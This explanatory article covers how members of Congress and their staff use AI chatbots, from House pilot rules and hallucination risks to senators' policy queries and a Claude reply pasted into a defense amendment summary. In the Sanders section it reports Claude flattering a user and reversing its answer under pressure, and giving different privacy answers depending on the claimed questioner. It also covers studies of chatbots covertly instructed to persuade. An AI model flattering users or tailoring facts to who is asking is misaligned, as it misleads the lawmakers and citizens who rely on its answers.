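# How Members of the US Congress and Their Staff Use AI Chatbots and AI-Generated Content

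## How congressional offices work and when chatbots arrived

Members of the United States Congress and their staff use AI chatbots to write speeches and news releases, sort constituent mail, prepare hearing questions and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story based on interviews with more than two dozen of them. A few months earlier, Bobic and Larreal (2026), writing for the news outlet NOTUS, spoke to over a dozen Democratic senators who were trying out chatbots. One of them, Cory Booker of New Jersey, also wants the party to use AI in its messaging. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reported that lawyers who draft legislation for the House complained that fixing a chatbot's bill takes longer than drafting one.

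A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Copilot, that answers typed or spoken requests using a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. How chatbots change Congress depends on who did the writing before they arrived, and members seldom did it themselves.

### Who writes for a member of Congress

Each of the 435 representatives and 100 senators has a member office, the staff who work for that lawmaker in Washington and in the home district or state. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as interns or part-time workers, under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023). The number of House staff of all kinds barely grew between 1977 and 2023, from 8,831 to 9,247, according to Petersen's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*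 (2023).

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) draws on 1,377 job advertisements, which give a fair idea of who writes what in a congressional office. Legislative assistants draft bills and amendments and write floor statements. Press secretaries write press releases, opinion articles and speeches, and legislative correspondents draft replies to constituents. Legislative correspondent and press assistant jobs are generally entry-level, and offices hiring legislative assistants typically ask for at most two years of relevant experience on Capitol Hill. Recent graduates with a lot to write therefore often produce much of the text that goes out under a member's name.

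Committees have their own staff. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003) lists their work as hearings, committee reports and markups (sessions at which a committee amends a bill). Legal scholars long argued over how far to trust legislative history, the reports and statements that accompany a bill on its way to becoming law, though no one had established who in Congress drafts them. To find out, Cross (2020) interviewed staffers from both parties for *Legislative History in the Modern Congress*.

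Several congressional offices serve members and committees of both parties. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers questions and writes reports for any member who asks, and describes itself as "nonpartisan shared staff" (quoted in Crane-Hirsch, *Speechwriting Resources*). Each chamber also has an Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' proposals into statutory text. A legislative assistant may therefore "draft" a bill by describing what it should do, and a lawyer in that office then works out the legal wording. In the House, the office of the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) buys and approves technology. In the Senate, the office of the Sergeant at Arms runs the computers and approves software.

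Ghostwriting is an old and open practice in Congress. Henry Fountain Ashurst, a senator from Arizona from 1912 to 1941, once inserted a dissertation on the subject into the Congressional Record, the official record of what members of both chambers say and submit. In excerpts printed by Time, Ashurst credited the emperor Nero's speeches to Nero's minister Seneca. The Los Angeles Times' *Quotable Congress Gets Ideas From Single Source* (1989) treated ghostwriters as common knowledge in Washington and reported that members also got their quotations from the Congressional Research Service, which had fielded such requests for 50 years. The service also publishes a guide for ghostwriters, *Speechwriting in Perspective*. It covers speeches that staff write for members, often against deadlines that leave almost no time for revision, and an instant first draft would understandably appeal to someone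 working that way.

Members already give speeches written by others, so a chatbot's speech is not new in that respect. The Post's reporters wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the difference is that a member can summon or fire a speechwriter, whereas a chatbot is the product of a company that Congress is supposed to regulate. A more mundane difference may be that a member who doubts a figure in a draft can ask the aide who wrote it for the source, but an aide who took the figure from a chatbot without checking has no answer.

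### Why each office sets most of its own rules

Congress has no single employer. Under the Committee on House Administration's handbook, each House member is an "authorized employing authority" who sets the terms of employment for the office's staff, within federal law and House rules. A member may, for example, offer or refuse telework without giving a reason. Senators also set their own employment policies. Congress therefore has more than 500 small workplaces, each with its own habits, and *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026) cites this as one reason why adopting AI on Capitol Hill is complicated. Central guidance goes to offices that work differently and staff who differ in experience.

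The House's administrators accepted this from the start. In January 2024 John Clocker, then the deputy CAO, told the committee that oversees House operations that each member would have to "prescribe the level" of AI use in their office, whatever policies the House issued (Clocker, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Clocker recommended that offices write their own AI policies to suit the member's preferences and offered to help produce a template. The central offices can decide which chatbots staff may use on official business, and both chambers have since approved several, with some conditions. But they have much less say over whether an aide asks one of those chatbots for a list of newspapers or for the member's next speech. In the Senate, Bobic and Larreal found some offices that prohibit AI outright and others that were still writing handbooks for it.

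All congressional offices must keep official work separate from campaigning. Members may not use official resources, meaning publicly funded staff, accounts and mail, to seek votes. In the House, an annual allowance for each member funds these resources, and the Committee on House Administration's handbook bars members from spending it on campaign expenses or a party's campaign-related costs. Campaign funds also may not pay for an office's official communications, staff or information technology services, apart from handheld devices. Under that wording, a campaign could not buy a chatbot subscription that an office uses to answer its mail.

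The boundary between official and campaign work matters for AI because one person can do both, and texts or images from the same chatbot can fall under quite different rules depending on who paid for them and what they were for. A representative's weekly newsletter, for example, is official, and a House body called the Communications Standards Commission regulates it. A video attacking the same representative's opponent is campaign material, so House rules on official communications do not govern it.

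### How a chatbot writes, and why it can be wrong

In a January 2023 interview, Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that chatbots are not intelligent in the human sense but use over a trillion parameters to "predict the next word" (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, *Rep. Jake Auchincloss uses ChatGPT artificial intelligence to write House speech*, 2023).

The parameters are numbers. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a piece of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. The computer repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. When a staffer types a request, the model computes which words are likely to follow, adds a word or part of one, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

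Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge, so a chatbot's answers are often right. But the same process can also produce false sentences, which can be as probable and well formed as true ones. This causes problems with legislation. A House bill citation consists of "H.R.", a number and the number of a Congress, and a model trained on thousands of these citations can easily produce one for a bill that doesn't exist. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Many chatbots can now search the web or read a document before answering, which helps, but the model still composes the answer by predicting text and can misreport what it has read.

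Congress has known about the problem for as long as it has had chatbots. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, stated on its website in early 2023 that the program "can occasionally produce incorrect answers". Clocker told the committee that staff in the House's first trial had reported weaknesses in four areas: questions about legislative text, compilations of court cases, the context of social media posts, and the member's own voice and style. Chatbots tend to hallucinate in the first two. More than two years later, staffers told the Post's reporters that the tools still occasionally invented bills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

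### The firsts of 2023 and 2024

On January 25, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Rep. Jake Auchincloss read a two-paragraph, chatbot-generated speech on the House floor. The speech was about a bill to create a joint AI research center with Israel. *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press report that Auchincloss's office reposted, includes part of the prompt, which asked for "100 words to deliver on the floor of the House of Representatives". His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech in Congress. About a dozen colleagues were present, and Auchincloss was willing to bet that none of them could tell a chatbot had written it.

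It is slightly unclear how much of the speech was AI-generated. The Associated Press reported that Auchincloss refined the prompt several times to get the text. But the Committee on House Administration wrote in a December 2024 report on its AI work that he and his team had "reviewed, refined, and edited" the speech itself several times. The difference is small, but the same uncertainty arises whenever somebody calls a text AI-written, because people choose the request and often change the result.

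The next day Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution supporting congressional attention to AI. ChatGPT had written it from a two-sentence prompt that began, "You are Congressman Ted Lieu." Lieu's office announced the resolution in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Auchincloss wanted to start a debate before AI outran Congress, as social media had, and Lieu wanted to press for regulation. Both demonstrations worked only because the members announced them, so they are poor evidence of how offices were getting their work done.

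Better evidence begins in April 2023, when the House's digital service obtained 40 licenses for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. FedScoop, which broke the story, called it the first publicized use of the tool by Congress. Offices told FedScoop they were using it to summarize speeches and to draft constituent replies, press documents, policy papers and, in some cases, bill language. The licenses went to staff of both parties, and the trial soon expanded beyond the original 40. By Clocker's count, its first phase included over 200 staffers from about 150 offices, who got free access in return for regular reports on what had worked and what had failed.

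A memo that the CAO, Catherine Szpindor, sent to House staff in June 2023 allowed ChatGPT Plus for "research and evaluation only" and forbade offices to build it into their regular workflow, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Staff could not enter sensitive data or paste in text that was not already public. Yet one trial participant, whom Clocker quoted to the committee, said the tool had shortened the office's response time on "all of our correspondence with constituents", which suggests that the office was using it in its regular work. By December the Committee on House Administration (2023) was reporting that the CAO might lift the restriction in 2024, and a House list of AI uses from the same month included help with drafting bills, limited to grammar, refinement and summary. At the January hearing, Clocker recommended chatbots for first drafts of memos, press releases and letters, as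 Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* reported.

The best-known congressional use of AI in 2024 was the cloning of Representative Jennifer Wexton's voice. Wexton, a Virginia Democrat, has progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that had taken away most of her ability to speak. An ordinary text-to-speech app let her address the House, but in a robotic voice. ElevenLabs then offered to build a model of her own voice. Michigan Public's *A neurological disease stole Rep. Jennifer Wexton's voice* (2024) reports that her staff supplied more than an hour of recordings, mostly of floor speeches, and that a few days later the company had a near copy of her voice from before the illness. On July 25, 2024, she used it to give the first House floor speech in a voice cloned by AI.

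Wexton's voice clone is technically close to a deepfake, which is AI-generated audio or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something. Her Virginia colleague Don Beyer called it a "good deepfake". But unlike Auchincloss, who read out words a machine had written, Wexton wrote her own words and used AI to voice them. In ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, the Associated Press reports seeing her type the text, move it around with a stylus and press play. Her clone belongs with assistive tools such as hearing aids and screen readers, and should not be counted as an early instance of AI doing a member's writing.

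Routine use followed much more quietly. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* identified representatives of both parties with paid chatbot subscriptions, including Democrat Nanette Barragán and Republican Randy Feenstra. By 2026, staff were using chatbots for ordinary tasks. Sydney Broome, the 22-year-old press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields of Louisiana, asked Claude for the newspapers, television stations and reporters in a town she did not know well, then called each reporter. She told the Post's reporters, in an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that AI saves her three or four hours a week and that she will not use it for anything in her boss's name. A House subcommittee went further, using AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write questions for them.

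None of this AI use is labeled. In early 2024, the Committee on House Administration noted that the House's standards for official communications did not require members to tell constituents when information was AI-generated, although the commission in charge had agreed to review those standards. Outsiders therefore learn about routine use from interviews, spending records, or an office's mistakes. Auchincloss, who publicized the speech in 2023, now has an office chatbot called the "JDA bot", after his initials, but does not use it to write his speeches. Bobic and Larreal reported that his staff have fed it every public text he has written so that it can keep track of his positions.

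## Senators who put policy questions to a chatbot

Staff do most of the chatbot work on Capitol Hill, but some members also ask questions themselves. Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican who was running for governor in 2026, talks to ChatGPT during long drives across the state, and it answers in a synthetic voice. He asks about Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people on low incomes. Tuberville told the Post that it was "kind of like you can sit there and talk to an expert", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He added that you can't know whether the answers are entirely correct, but that they "put you on the right path".

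Raw Story's *Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT how to vote during long Alabama drives* (2026) gave the same anecdote a more alarming headline. Neither the Post's article nor Raw Story's own text supports it, since both mention only policy questions about the two health programs. Asking a chatbot how Medicaid works is roughly like consulting a briefing paper, whereas asking it how to vote hands over the decision. The Post did not print any of Tuberville's questions or the answers he got, so the quality of those answers is hard to judge, though tests of chatbots on similar questions give some idea.

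### What a driver cannot check

In the older design for voice chatbots, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. Newer systems use a single model that takes in and produces sound, which shortens the pause before a reply and makes the chatbot easier to interrupt. In both designs, the model composes its answer by prediction, as it does in writing, and the voice sounds equally confident whether a figure is right or wrong.

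A user who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen has some means of checking it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a platform built for a persuasion experiment, with the usual features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When its chatbot searched the web, a small label marked each claim that had a source, and a row beneath the reply opened into a full list of sources. The platform also had a hands-free voice mode, but a driver using such a mode cannot safely look at labels or lists, or glance back at a number to see which year or state it referred to. The driver can ask for the sources aloud, but hearing the name of a government website is a poor substitute for reading the page. Representative Mark Alford of Missouri, a former journalist, told NOTUS in 2025 that he says "Please cite your sources" to Grok.

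Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care and foreign affairs. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Citations are useful only to people who open them. Election news changes quickly, so the 36% figure should not be applied to answers about Medicaid, but someone who hears an answer is even less likely than someone who reads it to notice a buried error.

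### One Medicaid question, several answers

If a senator asks how much a parent can earn and still get Medicaid, there is no single answer, because each state sets its own limits within federal rules and those limits change over time. Pregnant women and infants also have different limits from parents.

For *Right Number, Wrong State*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in every state and the District of Columbia as of July 2025. Each model answered all 153 questions twice, without web search. For parents in Oklahoma, Claude gave 41% of the federal poverty level both times, or about $10,900 a year for a family of three. Oklahoma's limit had been 41% in 2018, but in 2025 that was the limit in Iowa, not Oklahoma.

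The date of a figure can matter even when a state changes nothing, because some states fix the income limit for parents in dollars, and that amount becomes a smaller percentage of the poverty level as the level rises each year. Published figures also differ in whether they include a 5-point disregard, which is income that the rules let some applicants leave out. Maryland's limit for pregnancy coverage, for example, is 264% of the poverty level with the disregard and 259% without it, a difference of about $1,300 a year for a family of three. GPT gave 259% as the limit for Louisiana.

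A senator who heard only the income limit for Oklahoma's parent group might wrongly conclude, even if the figure was correct, that the state leaves most of its poor parents without Medicaid. Oklahoma expanded Medicaid in 2021 to cover most adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty level, so a parent who earns too much for the parent group can often qualify through the expansion.

In Feng's test, Claude answered 59% of questions on pregnancy correctly, 48% on infants and 21% on parents. GPT scored 57%, 68% and 28%. Some of the wrong answers on parents were the right figure with the disregard added, and counting those as right would raise both models' scores on parents to about 40%. In 10 of the 153 cases for Claude and 25 for GPT, the model twice gave another state's current figure, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake. Those figures did not match the right state's limit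 for the same group in any year Feng checked, back to 2018.

Feng tested the models' memory, with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or nearly off. A chatbot that looks up the current table should do much better. ChatGPT can search the web, but a driver may not know whether it did. A senator's staff would have less trouble finding the correct answers, because Feng took them from a data book by the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, which advises Congress.

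Chatbots can still make mistakes when they have the rules. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* describes a test in which six models used South Korea's official guidelines to decide 222 cases. They got between 77.9% and 88.7% right. They did well when a patient was clearly eligible or ineligible, but when a case lacked the information needed to decide, they recognized this only 44.6% to 70.3% of the time. Someone asking a casual question in a car is likely to leave out the household's size or the applicant's age, so the question resembles the cases the models handled less well.

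Chatbots do better on general health guidance. *Healthy LLMs* (2025) tested models on nearly 8,000 multiple-choice questions about UK government public health information, and the best scored over 90%, above the human baseline. The models could pick the right answer from a list, which a senator's question does not supply.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told Bobic and Larreal that people can be wrong too, but that AI is "wrong more often". This is not obvious for Medicare. Dugan and Peterson sent mystery shoppers to the State Health Insurance Assistance Program, whose counselors give free advice on Medicare. Faegre Drinker's *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (2025) reports that across 184 encounters, only 26.1% of answers about whether a particular clinician was in a plan's network were accurate, the worst result for any question.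 AIS Health's *Mystery Shopping Study Reveals Flaws in SHIP's Medicare Counseling Services* (2025) reports that results were especially poor for people who have both Medicare and Medicaid. None of these studies put the same questions to counselors and chatbots, so they don't show which is better.

The Center for Medicare Advocacy, an advocacy group for Medicare patients, nonetheless firmly opposes relying on AI tools for now. Its *AI RFI Statement* (2026) says there is "no evidence that AI tools are ready" to guide people's choice of Medicare coverage. Tuberville probably had a different purpose, since he seems to have wanted to understand the programs. If he misunderstood them, the mistake would do no harm until it reached a speech or a bill, but it could then affect far more people than one bad choice of plan.

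### Asking for data and asking for analysis

Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, consulted Claude on his phone during a hearing in April 2026. He was about to press Energy Secretary Chris Wright on the Trump administration's cancellation of renewable energy projects and wanted details about wind and solar capacity, which Claude supplied instantly. King, then 82, told Bobic and Larreal that he used it "all the time". He said he found it very useful for data but that you have to be careful when it offers analysis.

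However, Feng's results show that models can fail badly on plain numbers. Energy data are also easy to misread. A wind farm's capacity is the most power it can produce at once, and its average output over a year is much lower. A senator who confuses the two can greatly overstate how much electricity wind produces.

A better reason for King's distinction is that an aide can check a number against an official table in a minute, but nobody can look up whether an analysis is sound. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions* (2026), a paper that tests chatbots on Romanian Senate bills, treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which a politician who delegates analysis has less information about the work than the person or chatbot that did it. Even checking a number may take too long in a hearing, where a senator has only a short time to question the witness.

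Many of the uses members describe are simple lookups. Representative Aaron Bean, a Florida Republican, said he might ask ChatGPT for the unemployment rate in 1978. That question carries little risk of error because the figure is national and nearly 50 years old, and NOTUS got a plausible 6.1% when it tried. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was still avoiding AI in June 2025 because she doubted its accuracy. By December she was pausing her reading to ask ChatGPT how many people live in Mississippi and how many of them are small children or over 65, according to Business Insider's *Politicians are slowly but surely starting to try out AI for themselves*. She still caught occasional hallucinations. In Business Insider's *Lawmakers are beginning to grapple with how their staff use AI*, Warren compared a policy on chatbots to a policy on whether people could Google something,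 and said it was important to verify the answers.

While working on a bipartisan housing bill that passed in 2026, Representative Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, asked a chatbot where private equity was buying up single-family homes, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The question is hard because the answer depends on which buyers count as private equity and who has tracked their purchases. The reply would look like data but contain a good deal of analysis.

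Schatz also used AI to analyze the many funding requests from nonprofits that he reviews as a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee. An error in that analysis could hurt an applicant who never learns of it. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who wants strict regulation of AI to protect children, told Business Insider that he uses AI "despite the fact that I think it's going to destroy us". He uses Claude as a thesaurus or to fix a phrase that isn't working, and can judge the result himself.

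Representative Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, asked Microsoft Copilot what was written on the bullet casings of the man accused of murdering Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist whom a gunman killed in September 2025. By Huffman's account, Copilot repeatedly answered that Kirk was alive and that the assassination was a conspiracy theory, even after he gave it information to the contrary. The likely cause is that the model was trained on text written before the killing and either did not search for news or gave too little weight to what it found. Huffman recognized the error because he knew Kirk was dead ("It was freaking weird," he said), but a user might not notice the same fault in an answer about a Medicaid rule that had changed a few months earlier.

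Other members have avoided chatbots, though those who do may soon start using them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and critic of AI companies, told NOTUS in 2025 that neither he nor his staff used AI. By December he had asked ChatGPT about the Puritans in the 1630s and found it "returned a lot of good information". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he had not had time to try it. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois told Bobic and Larreal in April 2026 that he would be careful because he did not completely trust chatbots.

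### Bernie Sanders interviews Claude

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, is one of the AI industry's loudest critics in Congress. On March 19, 2026, he published a nine-minute video in which he interviewed Claude about privacy and the political influence of AI companies, according to IBTimes UK (2026). The video drew over two million views. Sanders told Bobic and Larreal that people can't understand what they're talking about without getting a sense of the technology.

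When Sanders asked about a moratorium on AI data centers, Claude first answered that there were tradeoffs and that strict rules on collecting and using data might work better than a pause. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to stop such rules. Claude then told him he was "absolutely right", called its earlier answer naive and endorsed the moratorium. Sanders had supported one since December 2025 (Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later announced a bill to impose one (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

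Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, saw the exchange as a clear case of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. To demonstrate this, he told Claude he wanted to show how silly such interviews were, then interviewed it about the video. In line with that aim, Claude called Sanders's questions leading and defended its maker's privacy practices. Masnick published the result on Techdirt as *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) and warned readers to trust it no more than they trusted Sanders's version.

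Masnick's reading is probably right, but the reversal alone does not prove it. Sanders had given Claude a reason, and a human adviser might also change a recommendation after hearing that the preferred option could not pass. Still, it looks bad that Claude gave way so completely, without questioning the premise or asking whether the same companies would oppose a moratorium just as much. A fairer test would give Claude an equally good argument for the opposite position and check whether it gave way again. The test would also have to start in a new conversation, and there is no public record of what Sanders's team typed before filming.

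Will Manidis tried a simpler comparison and posted the results online. He asked Claude the same privacy question twice, once claiming to be Sanders and once claiming to be Donald Trump. Gizmodo reported that Claude described data collection on a huge scale to "Sanders" and played the matter down to "Trump". This comparison isolates the effect of the questioner's identity better than either interview does, but a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so a single pair is weak evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tests this more systematically, with two questions for each of 50 government benefits, one from a person who qualifies and one from a person who doesn't, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

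Senators who want advice from a chatbot would do better to leave out their name and position and ask for the best case against their view. They also shouldn't take firmness as a sign of accuracy, since Claude dropped a reasonable answer under mild pressure, while Copilot, in Huffman's account, stuck to a false one despite all the evidence.

### Whether chatbots change their users' views

Sanders's opinion did not change during his interview. Other users do change their minds, and several large experiments have measured by how much.

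A chatbot changes opinions most when someone instructs it to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. A follow-up of some GPT-4o conversations found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

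The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction, that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This matters for King's distinction because a user who asks only for data may still be persuaded by a long series of figures, including false ones.

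The choice of chatbot can matter too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four chatbots on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, and found that Anthropic's models tended to be more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Tuberville presumably did not tell ChatGPT to change his mind. The closest experiment to this kind of ordinary questioning is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots that had not been told to persuade them. A control group talked to the chatbots about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. On US political issues, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from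 0 to 10. This figure overstates the chatbots' influence because it counts movement in either direction and includes the small differences that appear whenever people answer the same question twice. The shift was still significantly larger than in the control group.

Some of that influence may be welcome. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. On average, the chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as the polls had. Unlike the chatbots, the polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, apparently because participants talked to people who disagreed with them.

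Velez and colleagues tested the fear that a company might quietly instruct its chatbot to push a policy. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

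The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, this amounts to about 1 percentage point for the hidden approach, too little to distinguish from zero, and 21 points for the open one. In the hidden-persuasion group, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the topic. The brief mentions also did little to persuade the users who saw them.

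These participants were ordinary adults, mostly paid online volunteers, and many had probably given the subject little thought. A senator, by contrast, has usually taken public positions on major issues and hears arguments about them from expert aides, lobbyists and colleagues. Velez and colleagues note that the most politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade, and they chose basic income as a topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to change many Senate votes on abortion or taxes.

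Senators are more exposed in another respect. Hidden persuasion failed partly because ordinary users seldom talk about politics, but Tuberville brings up Medicare and Medicaid himself, on drives long enough for a real conversation. Congress also has to decide many technical matters on which a senator may have no settled opinion, such as how a state should count an applicant's income. The results for ordinary adults may be a better guide on those matters. Tuberville's health policy aide would be the obvious person to catch a mistake, but Tuberville would have to mention ChatGPT's answer to him first.

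## The chatbot reply pasted into a defense bill amendment summary

In June 2026, a staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, pasted part of a conversation with Claude into the public summary of an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. The act is the annual bill that sets military policy and authorizes defense spending.

The summary opened with "increasing example specific factors" and "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that these phrases were followed by the time 11:25 AM, four question marks and the words "Claude responded:". A screenshot spread on social media, and on June 24 a reporter asked Luna what she would say to critics who thought a chatbot was writing her legislation.

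### What an amendment summary is for

Members proposed more than 1,200 amendments to the 2026 bill, too many for the House to debate one by one. For major bills, the House usually adopts a structured rule, a resolution that allows floor votes only on amendments its Rules Committee has picked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* (2026), the committee first announces which text members should amend and sets a deadline, in this case 5 p.m. on June 18. It directs members to get drafting help from the Office of Legislative Counsel, ask the Budget Committee about costs, and check with the House parliamentarian that the amendment doesn't break any rules. A staffer then files the amendment through an online form that works only on the House network. The committee posts the amendment on its website and labels it if it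 is late.

Each amendment comes with a summary. The House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee 101 Handout*, from 2013, asked for one or two sentences, though some offices now write a long paragraph. The summary has no legal force, because the House votes on the amendment's text, and the Pentagon has to follow that text if the bill becomes law. The committee noted in the rule for the previous year's defense bill that its summaries were "derived from information provided by sponsors", so it was not vouching for them.

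Summaries still matter, because hardly anyone will read 1,200 amendments. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists each amendment's sponsors, status and summary, and an aide in another office would probably read only that entry before deciding whether to open the text. A misleading summary could therefore affect how members vote, even though it can't change the amendment itself.

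### What the pasted words show

The words before the time are probably the end of the staffer's own message, since Claude's answer starts after the label. They look like part of a sample summary that the staffer may well have given Claude to imitate. Summaries often end with a formula such as "Identical to H.R. 4469 (119th Congress)", which Representative Dina Titus of Nevada used for one of her amendments, and "example specific factors" reads like a placeholder.

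If so, the reference to H.R. 100 seems to have come from the person using the chatbot rather than from a hallucination.

Claude's answer itself was usable. *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI to Write a Defense Bill* (Griffing, 2026) quotes the start of it, which describes an order to the Secretary of Defense to designate military activities at the southwest land border as a named operation. The clean summary in *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments for Republican members, begins with all 23 words of that quotation. Somebody appears to have deleted the stray text and kept Claude's wording.

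The clean summary is accurate but incomplete. It gives the 180-day deadline for the designation and lists the five items that the Pentagon would have to include in its annual budget request, among them a separate budget line and performance metrics. It omits two provisions in the full text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). One states that nothing in the section authorizes the use of military force, and the other excludes help to civilian law enforcement agencies from the definition of support of civil authorities. The second omission seems more important, because the Border Patrol is a law enforcement agency and readers might assume that the amendment covers military help to it. A person writing a two-sentence summary could easily have left out the same provisions.

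The committee's copy bears the file marks of the Office of Legislative Counsel and a time of 3:57 p.m. on June 22, four days after the deadline. Its file name contains digits that read as June 23, 11:26:10, about a minute after the time in the pasted line, and these probably record when the amendment was filed. The file name of another of Luna's amendments, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 19–33*, supports this. Its digits read as 4:44 p.m. on June 18, sixteen minutes before the deadline, and the committee did not mark that amendment late. If so, the staffer copied Claude's answer, pasted it into the form and filed it within 70 seconds, which would explain why nobody noticed the extra words.

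The lateness and the embarrassment did not hurt the amendment. The House took up the bill in July, and the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows members returning to it at 8:31 p.m. on July 21. Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama offered Luna's proposal in a package with dozens of others. Such packages get at most 40 minutes of debate, and the House adopted this one by voice vote. Members who wanted to know what was in the package would have had good reason to rely on the summaries.

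### Luna's explanations

"Not a shocker," Luna first wrote on X. "Most staff use it." She added that she had told her staff to double-check and be more thorough. Griffing reports that Luna later edited the post to say that they had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, but not on the amendment's text.

On June 24 she gave the reporter Pablo Manríquez much the same account. She said that a majority of people use AI for spell-checking, but that it is "actually not legal" to submit legislation to the House that way. She also described teasing her staff about the incident, saying "really? Summarize on Claude." The next day, *C'mon, you don't need an AI to check your spelling* (Cooper, 2026) reported her denial that AI had been used on the draft legislation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, she later told the Post's reporters that she liked Grok better but that her staffer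 preferred Claude, and that there was "nothing illegal about him doing a summary".

All of this is consistent with Claude having worked on the summary and not on the amendment. It is less clear whether Claude checked the spelling of a summary the staffer had written or wrote the summary itself, as "doing a summary" suggests. The pasted words suggest that Claude wrote it, because a request to check a draft would normally end with the draft, and this one seems to have ended with a sample unrelated to the border. Luna's joke about summarizing also suggests that Claude wrote the summary, though spell-checking remains possible because the draft could have come earlier in the message.

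Her claim about the amendment itself is harder to test. The file marks show that the text went through the Office of Legislative Counsel, and the date suggests that it was ready the day before the exchange with Claude. But the marks would look the same if a staffer had sent the lawyers a chatbot's draft to start from. There is no evidence that this happened. Some headlines went well beyond what the screenshot could support. *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill* (Houghtaling, 2026) refers to a whole bill, although the screenshot concerned only a summary of one amendment.

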